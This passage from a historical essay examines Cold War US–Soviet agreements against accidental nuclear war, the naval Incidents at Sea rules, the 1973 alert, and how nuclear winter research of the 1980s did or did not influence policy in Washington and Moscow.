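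Nuclear testing as a whole did not decrease in the same way. After the treaty, the United States conducted roughly 700 underground tests and the Soviet Union roughly 500, about twice as many as each had conducted before it. Both continued to develop new warheads. Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev sees possible end to Cold War* (1963) reports that Khrushchev said on 26 July that the treaty did not mean "an end of the arms race." The treaty was a narrow form of restraint because it limited only where the two countries could test.

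Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. This would be expected if the public had worried mainly about fallout, because people who mainly feared nuclear war had almost as much reason to protest in 1964 as in 1962.

### How much the crisis added

The evidence that the crisis contributed is stronger for the hotline than for the test ban. Before October 1962, both governments wanted better communications but had tied them to general disarmament. Within eight months of the crisis, they signed a separate agreement on the hotline. It is hard to think of another event that would have made them do this so soon.

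The crisis probably made both leaders more eager for a test ban and more willing to believe that the other wanted one. Kennedy wrote on 28 October that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger," and put a test ban among the priorities. But they missed the January deadline Kennedy had set before the crisis, failed to agree on inspections, and settled on a treaty close to the one they had been discussing in September 1962. The crisis may even have delayed the treaty by a few months. Without the crisis, though, the talks might have dragged on as they had since 1958.

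The main uncertainty is why Khrushchev gave up his demand for a moratorium on underground tests. Burr and Montford write that he rejected a limited ban out of hand until late spring 1963, so he changed his mind at least half a year after the crisis. Minutes of the Soviet leadership's discussions in May and June, or drafts of his 2 July statement, could settle this if they recorded his reasons. References to the risk of another crisis like Cuba would support fear as the explanation. If the leaders mostly discussed China, Germany or their scientists' readiness to test underground, the crisis was probably a much weaker cause.

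## Agreements against accidental nuclear war, 1971–1987

The hotline of 1963 let American and Soviet leaders exchange messages in a crisis, but it did not require either side to tell the other anything. Agreements in 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1987 added duties to warn, to consult and to keep warships apart, and the two governments improved the hotline in 1971 and 1984. The texts are unusually direct evidence that both governments feared nuclear war. In 1971 they signed a preamble about the "devastating consequences that nuclear war would have for all mankind." They repeated the idea in 1973, and in the 1987 agreement they added that nobody could win such a war. But a government can sign a preamble without giving anything up, so the duties that followed, and how the two sides carried them out, matter more.

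### Warning of accidents

The 1971 agreements came out of the SALT talks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the delegations found early on that both sides worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on the hotline. Both groups had drafts ready by the summer of 1971, and the two governments signed both agreements on 30 September, eight months before they signed SALT I.

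Under the Accident Measures Agreement, each government promised to:

- maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and improve them "as it deems necessary";
- notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless if it was its own;
- notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war;
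- announce in advance any missile launch that would travel beyond its own territory toward the other country.

Only the last of these was easy to check, because the other side's warning systems would probably detect the launch anyway. A government that kept quiet about a false alarm ran little risk of discovery. Each government also decided for itself what it needed to do about safeguards.

Mowatt-Larssen, in the comments that Fulham collected, lists the 1971 agreement among the results of the Cuban crisis. The connection is loose. The agreement came nine years later, and the State Department's account describes a general worry that a malfunction, a human mistake or a misread event could start a war despite every precaution, without mentioning any crisis. Both governments could have had that worry without Cuba, although the crisis had given them a vivid example of the danger.

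The hotline agreement signed the same day added two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, to address a weakness in the original cable, which ran through four other countries. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile equipment so that leaders could send maps and pictures as well as typed text.

### Rules for the two navies

In the 1960s, as the Soviet navy grew, its ships and aircraft met American ones more often and behaved more dangerously. American and Soviet warships scraped hulls in the Sea of Japan in 1967. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close past the American carrier *Essex* several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, counts the crash among the events that led to the naval agreement. But Washington had already proposed talks in March, according to the Federation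 of American Scientists, so the crash could at most have strengthened the case for them.

The Soviet Union did not agree to talks on incidents at sea until November 1970. In a review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney (2019) reports that Soviet officials then welcomed the talks, apparently because they feared that a rash young officer might start a confrontation between the superpowers. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated the agreement in only two sessions of nine days each.

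The Incidents at Sea Agreement barred captains and pilots from simulating attacks on the other side's forces, disrupting their formations, performing aerobatics over their ships or shining lights at their ships' bridges. Ships shadowing the other navy had to keep a safe distance, and each side had to give several days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships.

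Checking compliance required no inspectors, because the crew targeted in a mock attack could see it happen. Complaints went through the naval attachés in each capital, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them.

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but he does not define an incident. Relations were also improving, which may explain part of the fall. A harder test came in autumn 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war. Each fleet was supporting its own allies, but no serious incident occurred between them.

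The agreement also survived the end of détente. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, a landing ship it had sent to watch exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the American navy considered postponing that year's review of the agreement. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress and that Moscow might call a postponement a breach. The Americans went to Moscow in May, where their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan, but they declined the usual excursions outside the capital.

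In 1983 John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped." He added that after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. Lehman's account is better evidence than the annual totals because it describes how complaints changed behaviour on both sides. But it is an American account, and McKinney criticises Winkler's history for using almost no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers agreed that the reviews worked, or whom they blamed for the incidents.

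### The dispute over the 1973 text

In 1972 Moscow proposed a treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. This went much further than a duty to report accidents. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if a Soviet invasion of Western Europe was succeeding, and the Soviet Union had the larger army there. A firm promise would have weakened that threat without reducing the Soviet army.

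American officials therefore asked about exceptions. In its answer of 7 September, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, Moscow conceded that either country could use nuclear weapons to defend an ally against a conventional attack. But both would then have to "localize" their use and avoid striking each other with nuclear weapons. In practice, that could have meant a nuclear war in Germany that spared Soviet and American territory. Moscow refused any exception for countries without a formal alliance, such as those in the Middle East.

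A note dated 13 September listed four objections: an agreement must not suggest that the two countries would run the world jointly, leave either free to wage nuclear war on others, make conventional war look legitimate, or cast doubt on existing alliances. The Office of the Historian attributes the note to Moscow in *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), but the note opens with "The President has considered our discussions," and its objections match the American position.

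On 2 October, Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, argued over an American draft in which the two countries "intend to work toward the establishment of binding obligations" against nuclear use. Gromyko complained that this was only an intention and that avoiding an obligation was "tantamount to justifying the use of nuclear weapons." According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked whether the Americans intended to use nuclear weapons. Kissinger said obviously not, and explained that America's allies depended more on them for their defence.

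Kissinger largely prevailed. In the final *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, signed on 22 June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that removing the danger of nuclear war was "an objective of their policies." Each promised not to use force against the other, the other's allies or third countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security." If a risk of nuclear conflict appeared, they would consult each other at once. Article VI left alliance commitments unchanged.

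Reporters noticed how little the agreement required. At the news conference that day, reproduced in CVCE's *News Conference by Henry Kissinger (22 June 1973)* (1973), one compared it to an endorsement of motherhood, and another asked whether the exception in Article II was a hole big enough for a truck. Kissinger answered that a country looking for an excuse to go to war would find one, and he conceded that there was "nothing self enforcing" about the document. The agreement did not renounce the use of nuclear weapons if war broke out.

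The Soviet Union also approached Britain about joining the agreement. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé suspected that such approaches might be meant to isolate China. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) records that Brezhnev proposed a non-use treaty again in November 1974, to President Ford. Either fear of nuclear war or a wish to divide NATO would have led a Soviet leader to propose such a treaty, so the proposals alone do not show which motive mattered more.

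### The alert of October 1973

The agreement faced its first serious test four months after it was signed. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October, and by 23 October a ceasefire was breaking down while Israeli forces advanced toward Suez. Brezhnev sent Nixon a hotline message that arrived at 12:36 p.m. Nixon replied 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m., according to the notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). During the Cuban crisis, a letter had taken hours to arrive.

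Faster messages did not prevent the confrontation. At 10 p.m. on 24 October another letter arrived. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that otherwise the Soviet Union might have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally." Kissinger later wrote that he wanted to refuse in a way that would shock Moscow into dropping the idea. Early on 25 October American officials raised their forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

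The 1973 agreement called for urgent consultation in such a situation, but Washington ordered the alert without first consulting Moscow. American radio stations were reporting it before Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned the Soviet embassy. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) suggested that Moscow use Article IV to demand an explanation. He wanted to make the demand public to counter the American claim that firmness had stopped a Soviet intervention, so he valued the article partly as propaganda.

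Brezhnev's reply that day mentioned neither the agreement nor the alert. He wrote that the Soviet Union had sent 70 observers to Cairo and would cooperate with American ones, according to the text Dobrynin passed on (Dobrynin, 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*). The two leaders did consult, in that they exchanged letters, but Kennedy and Khrushchev had done the same in 1962 without any agreement. It is hard to find anything that either government did differently in October because of the June agreement.

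Each side also misread the other. Kissinger told Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, that Moscow was exploiting a president crippled by the Watergate scandal. Dobrynin thought the White House was exaggerating the crisis to distract Americans from the scandal. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarises newer evidence that Soviet conduct was "simply a case of bad crisis management" and not a plan to undermine American influence.

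The episode complicates the view that shared fear leads to restraint. Kissinger's alert could frighten Moscow only because Soviet leaders took the risk of nuclear war seriously. A government that knows its rival fears nuclear war can use that fear to threaten it as well as to reach an agreement.

### The risk reduction centers

The agreement of 15 September 1987 was more modest and more practical. Each government set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in its own capital, and the two centers began work on 1 April 1988 with a satellite link that could send full texts and graphics. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had helped develop the American proposal, which Reagan and Gorbachev asked experts to explore in 1985. Warner had also signed the naval agreement when he was navy secretary.

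The U.S. State Department's *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* explains that the centers were to exchange routine notices and leave crises to the hotline and diplomats. At first they had to send only the missile launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required. The INF Treaty soon added notices about inspections and compliance, and a 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Later treaties added further types of notice. Most of these notices concerned launches and inspections that the other side could observe, so a missing or false one had a fair chance of being discovered.

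This is a stronger record than the 1973 agreement's, though it is little evidence of whether the centers helped prevent accidental war. Regular notices make officers less likely to mistake a test for an attack, but nobody can count how many mistakes they prevented. The centers' more visible contribution was helping the two sides carry out treaties that cut weapons.

### What is still in force

The hotline and the agreements of 1971, 1972, 1973 and 1987 were all in force in January 2020, with Russia having taken the Soviet Union's place, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The naval agreement renews automatically and the others have no end date, so all are probably still legally in force in 2026. Evidence that they are still used is easier to find for some than for others.

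The two navies held their annual review in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Winkler wrote that the negotiators had designed the agreement for such a period of tension. In November 2024 the Pentagon said Russia had used nuclear risk reduction channels to give notice shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. The 1973 consultation clause has no comparable record of use.

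### Why these agreements came more easily

In the earlier example of a two-state game, L was the loss from a nuclear disaster. Suppose a safety measure places a burden of c on a state and lowers the chance of disaster by d. The measure is worth adopting whenever d × L is greater than c. Even at L = 20, the lowest value in that example, a measure with a burden of 0.1 is worth adopting if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point. This is true whether or not the rival is building missiles. By contrast, a state that keeps a treaty limiting weapons may fall behind if its rival cheats.

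Governments still need an agreement, because many of these measures work only if both sides use the same signals, equipment and procedures. Once both sides have adopted them, neither gains much by abandoning them. A captain who ignores the agreed signals endangers his own ship too. The naval rules were therefore partly self-enforcing, whereas Kissinger admitted that the 1973 agreement was not. The Soviets still had some reason to break the naval rules, since harassing an American ship could keep it from observing a Soviet exercise.

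Inspection was rarely an obstacle either. Coe and Vaynman describe a trade-off in which inspectors who can catch cheating may also discover targets. This hardly arose for a fax machine or a rule against mock attacks. It would have arisen if the 1971 agreement had let each side examine the other's safeguards against unauthorised launch, but neither had to reveal them.

The measures were not perfectly neutral. Pedrozo argues that the naval agreement raised the Soviet navy's prestige by treating it as the American navy's equal. He also thinks the agreement worked because both navies wanted free access to the world's oceans. When a proposal threatened to change the military balance, as the non-use treaty did, talks took more than a year and produced a much weaker text. Shared fear of nuclear war was enough to produce agreement on warnings, but not on who would give up an advantage.

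### Restraint or safer rivalry

These agreements made the rivalry safer, but they did not limit the arsenals or slow the arms competition. The Soviet stockpile kept growing, and the United States deployed more accurate weapons even as its own stockpile shrank. On the day he presented the 1973 agreement, Kissinger told reporters that the United States would not limit its forces alone while it was negotiating limits with Moscow.

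The agreements did restrain conduct, most clearly at sea. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the direct channel between the navies changed the two fleets' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy had. But the rules applied only on the high seas. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit through another country's coastal waters. At that summer's review a Soviet admiral called such operations "unnecessarily provocative." Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States stopped sending warships there to demonstrate it.

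## What nuclear winter research changed in Washington and Moscow

The agreements against accidental war dealt with how a nuclear war might start. In 1983 American and Soviet scientists published findings about what would happen afterwards. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the Northern Hemisphere, including the country that had attacked. If shared fear restrains rivals, this finding should have been unusually effective at restraining both governments, because it meant that a nuclear war would endanger even the winner.

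### From burning cities to lost sunlight

Earlier studies had focused on blast, radiation and damage to the ozone layer. *Reassessing the “Nuclear Winter” Theory* (Ichimasa, 2022) describes a 1975 American report that predicted a large war would cool the world by several tenths of a degree. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke from fires. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated how much that smoke would cool the ground. Their study, known as TTAPS from their initials, grew out of work on Martian dust storms, which warm the planet's atmosphere and cool its surface.

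The chain of events runs as follows.

1. Explosions over cities start fires across large areas.
2. The fires produce black, oily smoke, which rises high into the lower atmosphere. Firestorms may carry some of it into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and leaves the ground in shade.
4. Warm air above cold ground mixes very little, so the soot stays up longer. Winds spread it around the hemisphere and possibly across the equator.
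5. The ground cools until enough soot has fallen out to let the sunlight back in.

Ground-level explosions, such as those from attacks on missile silos, would add fine dust. Carl Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for policymakers published that winter, described several of the wars the group had simulated.

| War | Explosive power (megatons) | Explosions | Share aimed at cities and industry | Result |
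|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5,000 | 10,400 | 20 percent | Daylight falls to a few percent of normal |
| Missile silos only | 3,000 | 2,250 | None | Dust alone cools the land by something like 10°C |
| Cities only | 100 | 1,000 | All | Daylight falls to a few percent of normal |
| Severe full-scale war | 10,000 | 16,160 | 15 percent | Daylight falls to about 0.1 percent of normal |

In *Science* that December, the five scientists reported that in many wars of several thousand megatons, inland temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25°C. Even the 100-megaton attack on cities could keep the land below freezing for months in summer. By comparison, Sagan put the cooling in a typical ice age at about 10°C.

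The result for the 100-megaton war was the most surprising, because that war used less than 1 percent of the world's strategic arsenal. Part of the explanation is that smoke absorbs a share of whatever light reaches it. If one layer of smoke lets through 20 percent of the sunlight, a second identical layer lets through 20 percent of that, or 4 percent of the original. The second layer therefore removes only 16 percentage points, compared with 80 for the first. Once the sky is dark, more smoke blocks little additional light, though it can make the darkness last longer.

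The results also depended heavily on how much smoke a fire produces. Ichimasa reports that the baseline war would produce 225 million tonnes of smoke. Sagan's figures imply that only about 13 million tonnes would come from inner cities and about 124 million from suburbs, which leaves nearly 90 million for other fires, such as those in forests. Sagan put the threshold for severe cooling at roughly 100 million tonnes. In the cities-only war, 3.3 percent of the burned material became smoke, so about 30,000 square kilometres of city centre would have to burn to reach the threshold. At the 1.1 percent assumed for inner cities in the baseline war, the area would be about 90,000 square kilometres.

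The model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to move smoke sideways and no oceans to warm the coasts. Sagan estimated that a fuller model might reduce the predicted cooling by about 30 percent, for example from 40°C to 30°C.

Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had meanwhile done their own study. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), they found in August 1983 that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. They stressed the uncertainties but said their results were in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Their agreement is useful evidence because the laboratory had no motive to discredit nuclear weapons.

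### The Soviet model

In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences simulated a nuclear winter with a three-dimensional model that Sagan called "still very crude." Forty days after the simulated war, temperatures over much of the globe were 15 to more than 40°C lower. The cooling was worst in Afghanistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia, which suggested that neutral countries could suffer as badly as those at war.

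Sagan thanked his Soviet colleagues for "independent confirmations." But Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (1985) that the two Soviet scientists had taken their smoke estimates from the worst Western cases and adapted an obsolete American model of the atmosphere. If so, their work could test how winds and oceans would respond to a given amount of smoke, but it could not show that burning cities would produce that much. The work may still have mattered politically, since Soviet leaders could now hear about nuclear winter from Soviet scientists.

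### From winter to autumn

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, reviewed the evidence in December 1984. Its committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone, but said nobody could yet calculate them accurately. Weinberger cited a newer study of fires outside cities that examined 3,500 possible targets one by one. Its smoke estimates were about 30 times lower than those in TTAPS for a war in July and almost 300 times lower for one in January.

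The best-known revision came in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model that included oceans, seasons and the removal of smoke by rain. They found much weaker cooling, more like the arrival of autumn than of winter, and judged a worldwide apocalypse extremely unlikely. That March, GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a review by the investigative arm of Congress, had called the theory plausible but pointed to limited knowledge of fires, smoke and likely targets.

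A nuclear autumn could still be a catastrophe, because crops fail at temperatures well above freezing. An international study published the same year concluded that cooling of only a few degrees could reduce food supplies enough to expose one to four billion people to famine. By then the dispute was more about whether a large war would threaten everyone on Earth than about whether it would harm countries far from the fighting.

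Interest in nuclear winter declined after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists began using newer climate models to study smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* summarises recent modelling in which the cooling begins within weeks but is greatest two or three years after the war, whereas the 1983 study emphasised the first months. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had estimated.

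Congress asked for a new assessment, and a National Academies committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee described four possible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but did no modelling of its own. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether city fires would lift that much soot so high. The committee thought too many uncertainties remained to predict the effects of a particular war.

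Ross also observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually find severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt them. He attributes this partly to their institutions' interests. Those interests may explain which questions each group asks, but they can't establish which group is right about soot. Livermore's 1983 study also does not fit the pattern. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

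### Why an unanswered attack could still be suicide

Under ordinary deterrence, an attacker has to worry about whether its victim will retaliate. Sagan argued that, because of nuclear winter, a country that struck first could destroy itself "even if the attacked nation does not lift a finger to retaliate." He estimated that a first strike on the other side's missiles, bomber bases and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. The threshold for a climatic catastrophe was very roughly 500 to 2,000.

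A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the attacker gains 30 from a successful first strike and loses 200 if the other side retaliates. Without nuclear winter, the strike is worthwhile if the chance of retaliation is below 15 percent. Now suppose the strike might also cause a nuclear winter, in which the attacker would lose 100. If the attacker thinks the chance of this is above 30 percent, the strike is not worthwhile even if there is no chance of retaliation.

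Fear of nuclear winter could restrain both sides even if neither trusted the other. Moscow would not need to believe American promises, because an American attack would harm the United States anyway. Leaders would not have to be sure the science was right, but each side would need some reason to think the other took the danger seriously. Sagan noted that a doomsday machine is useless if the adversary does not know about it.

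The argument also depended on a weak part of the science. Many American silos stood among farmland and brush, far from large cities. An attack on the silos alone would produce mainly dust and smoke from burning vegetation, and the study that Weinberger cited had greatly reduced the estimate of vegetation smoke. Sagan had anticipated this objection, arguing that other military targets lay close to cities and forests, especially in Europe and Asia. The evidence for severe cooling was still stronger for a war that burned cities, but a leader planning a surprise attack might hope to avoid hitting them.

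The shared danger could also weaken deterrence. A country that had been attacked would know that retaliating might make the winter worse, and an aggressor might count on its reluctance. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) describes a version of this problem that J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, raised in January 1985. He warned that the Soviet Union might launch a conventional attack in Europe if it thought fear of nuclear winter would stop the United States from using nuclear weapons.

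Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Nuclear Winter* concluded that the Soviet Union would probably suffer more than the United States because it lay farther north and had less productive farms. That gave Moscow more reason to avoid a nuclear war, but also some reason to worry that Washington would be less afraid of one.

### How the same finding could justify new weapons

Sagan foresaw that a government worried about smoke could try to build weapons that start fewer fires. A one-kiloton warhead that burrowed two or three metres underground before exploding would leave a crater about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a silo if the warhead landed accurately. Several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. But a force that could disarm an enemy without endangering its owner's climate would look like preparation for a first strike, and the other side would have reason to respond.

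Sagan also expected people to use the theory to argue for missile defence, and thought they would be wrong. Under optimistic estimates, 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles would still get through. If the same share of the roughly 18,000 strategic warheads in the American and Soviet arsenals got through, 900 to 5,400 would explode, which could be enough to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan proposed cutting the arsenals by more than 90 percent instead.

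### What Washington did with the theory

Reagan referred to the research in an interview on 11 February 1985. Retro Report, a documentary producer, quotes him as saying that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war would bring "no victory for anyone." He then mentioned nuclear winter by name. The National Security Archive records that he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible."

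The remark shows that the president knew of the idea and was willing to repeat it in public. But he had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, so at most the idea gave him another reason for a belief he already held.

Weinberger sent his report to Congress the following month, as a law passed in 1984 required. He accepted that severe climatic effects were possible but thought that the science was far too uncertain to predict them. In his view the possibility "only strengthen[ed] the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and the policies already in place for doing so were "fundamentally sound." He then fitted nuclear winter into each of them:

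- On deterrence, he rejected the idea that the climate would deter Moscow by itself. The United States could not know whether Soviet leaders believed in nuclear winter, or whether they expected it to follow every attack that they might consider.
- On modernization, he argued that newer weapons were more accurate and could therefore be less powerful. A freeze on new weapons would stop this trend, which had already helped to shrink the stockpile's total explosive power. He also listed earth-penetrating warheads among possible future improvements.
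- On missile defence, he wrote that even a single layer might reduce the effects on the atmosphere more than any cuts that Moscow was likely to accept soon.

The report turned a warning about nuclear weapons into an argument for the weapons that the Pentagon was already buying. Weinberger said openly that these policies predated the research, so nuclear winter cannot have caused them. The report is therefore good evidence that officials can use a common danger to defend a buildup, but it does little to show that nuclear winter led to any additional weapons.

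Weinberger reasonably noted that the reductions both sides might accept in the near term would probably do little to lessen the consequences of a large war. His own government was proposing to leave each side 5,000 warheads on missiles. Sagan's threshold implied the same thing, and anyone who took it literally had little reason to value a modest treaty except as a first step toward much deeper cuts.

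George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, called the Pentagon's first report "mostly mush," according to Malhotra and Jaworek. Congress asked for a fuller one, but the second report, in March 1986, again recommended modernization and missile defence. Gertler had found it "disturbing" that some commentators saw no serious implications for strategy. He recommended avoiding cities and forests as targets and encouraging Moscow to take the theory seriously as well. A consultants' study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that investigated weapons effects, also questioned the choice of targets and existing plans for civil defence. The study did not represent official policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*.

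Malhotra and Jaworek find that the nuclear winter theory had no evident effect on American plans for using nuclear weapons, then or since. Those plans are among the government's most closely guarded secrets, so outsiders could easily have missed a small change in targets. Malhotra and Jaworek do find that officials considered the theory threatening enough to oppose. NATO, for example, stopped funding research into the effects of nuclear war. The theory clearly affected how the Pentagon and its allies defended their strategy.

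### Velikhov's circle in Moscow

The route to the Soviet leadership was shorter. In 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov became chairman of the new Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat. His deputies were the physicists Roald Sagdeev and Sergei Kapitsa and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin. The American physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with all four, recalls in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust" before Gorbachev became leader in March 1985.

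Kapitsa, who presented a popular science programme on Soviet television, became the committee's public voice on nuclear winter. In October 1983 he discussed the calculations from Moscow on American television. He also pointed out that Byron wrote his poem "Darkness" in 1816, when Europe had no summer because of a volcanic eruption.

However, the committee first wrote to von Hippel's organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, because Reagan's SDI speech had puzzled the committee's members. Its best-documented advice to Gorbachev also concerned missile defence. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a study that recommended cheap countermeasures rather than a Soviet copy of SDI. After hearing from Velikhov and Sagdeev, Gorbachev told *Time* in 1985 that such defences were "sheer fantasy." Von Hippel gives no comparable example of advice about nuclear winter changing a decision.

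In a 2000 interview with the American journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev recalled that Russian and American models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be to life on Earth, and that knowing this had encouraged him and his colleagues to act. This is the most direct evidence from either capital, but he gave it more than a decade after the events. It also does not show whether nuclear winter made him want to reduce nuclear weapons or gave him another argument for doing so. Von Hippel describes how Soviet reformers used him to provide foreign support for proposals they already favoured, and they could have used climate models the same way.

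### The dispute over its influence

The historian Paul Rubinson argues that other historians have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political campaign. Using American congressional papers, the Soviet press and letters from independent peace activists in Moscow, he finds that the theory shaped the American debate about nuclear weapons and resonated in the Soviet Union. The activists' independence makes their letters useful, but they had no power over the Soviet government, so the letters are better evidence of public concern than of official policy.

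Sceptics see no sign that the theory affected Soviet strategy. Weinberger thought Moscow treated it as "an opportunity for propaganda" and that any effect on Soviet forces had "so far been hidden from us." American intelligence analysts were more cautious. An assessment reproduced in the Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* shows that they thought they understood Soviet research fairly well, partly because they had questioned a scientist who had defected. They knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but not what the leaders privately believed.

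Both judgements date from before Gorbachev had made any decisions as leader, so they cannot show whether the theory influenced him. They are stronger evidence that it did not influence his predecessors. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, but earlier plans could explain the growth.

The agreements fit the theory only loosely. START I allowed each side 6,000 deployed strategic warheads, several times Sagan's threshold for both sides together, and neither START I nor the INF Treaty stopped either side from aiming at cities. The discussion at Reykjavik of abolishing nuclear weapons fits better. Nathan Sears counted nuclear winter among the cases he considered full or partial successes, but the evidence seems to support a partial success at most. Scientists in both countries described the same danger and the two leaders came to speak of it, but nobody has traced a particular limit or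 reduction to it.

Government records could show whether nuclear winter research changed policy. The Reagan Library holds White House files on nuclear winter, some of them still closed. The most useful would be briefings prepared for Reagan before his meetings with Gorbachev. Comparing secret American targeting guidance from before and after 1983 would also show whether planners began to avoid cities or forests because of smoke.

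On the Soviet side, historians would need Velikhov's memoranda to Gorbachev, minutes of the leadership's arms control discussions from 1985 to 1987, and any General Staff studies of climatic effects. If Gorbachev cited the research when he overruled the military or accepted terms he had previously refused, his later testimony would be much stronger evidence. If nuclear winter appeared only in instructions for speeches and newspapers, while the private discussions were about cost and SDI, Weinberger's suspicion would look better founded.

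## The 1983 war scare, the 1985 Geneva statement and the treaties that followed

The nuclear winter research appeared during one of the tensest autumns of the Cold War. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. American troops invaded Grenada in October, and the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in late November. Many histories also describe a war scare in which Soviet leaders nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack, and credit it with turning Reagan toward the talks that led to the treaties of 1987 and 1991. Even if Soviet leaders never panicked, Reagan may have believed they did and changed course as a result.

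### RYAN and Able Archer

RYAN, an acronym from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack," was a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise strike. In the standard account, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History follows, it began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a secret meeting that the Reagan administration was preparing for nuclear war. Possible warning signs included unusually full car parks in Washington, blood drives, museum closures and the mass slaughter of livestock.

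In Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 7 to 11 November, NATO headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. The script then had NATO strike cities in Eastern Europe with nuclear weapons and, when that failed to stop the advance, launch an all-out attack.

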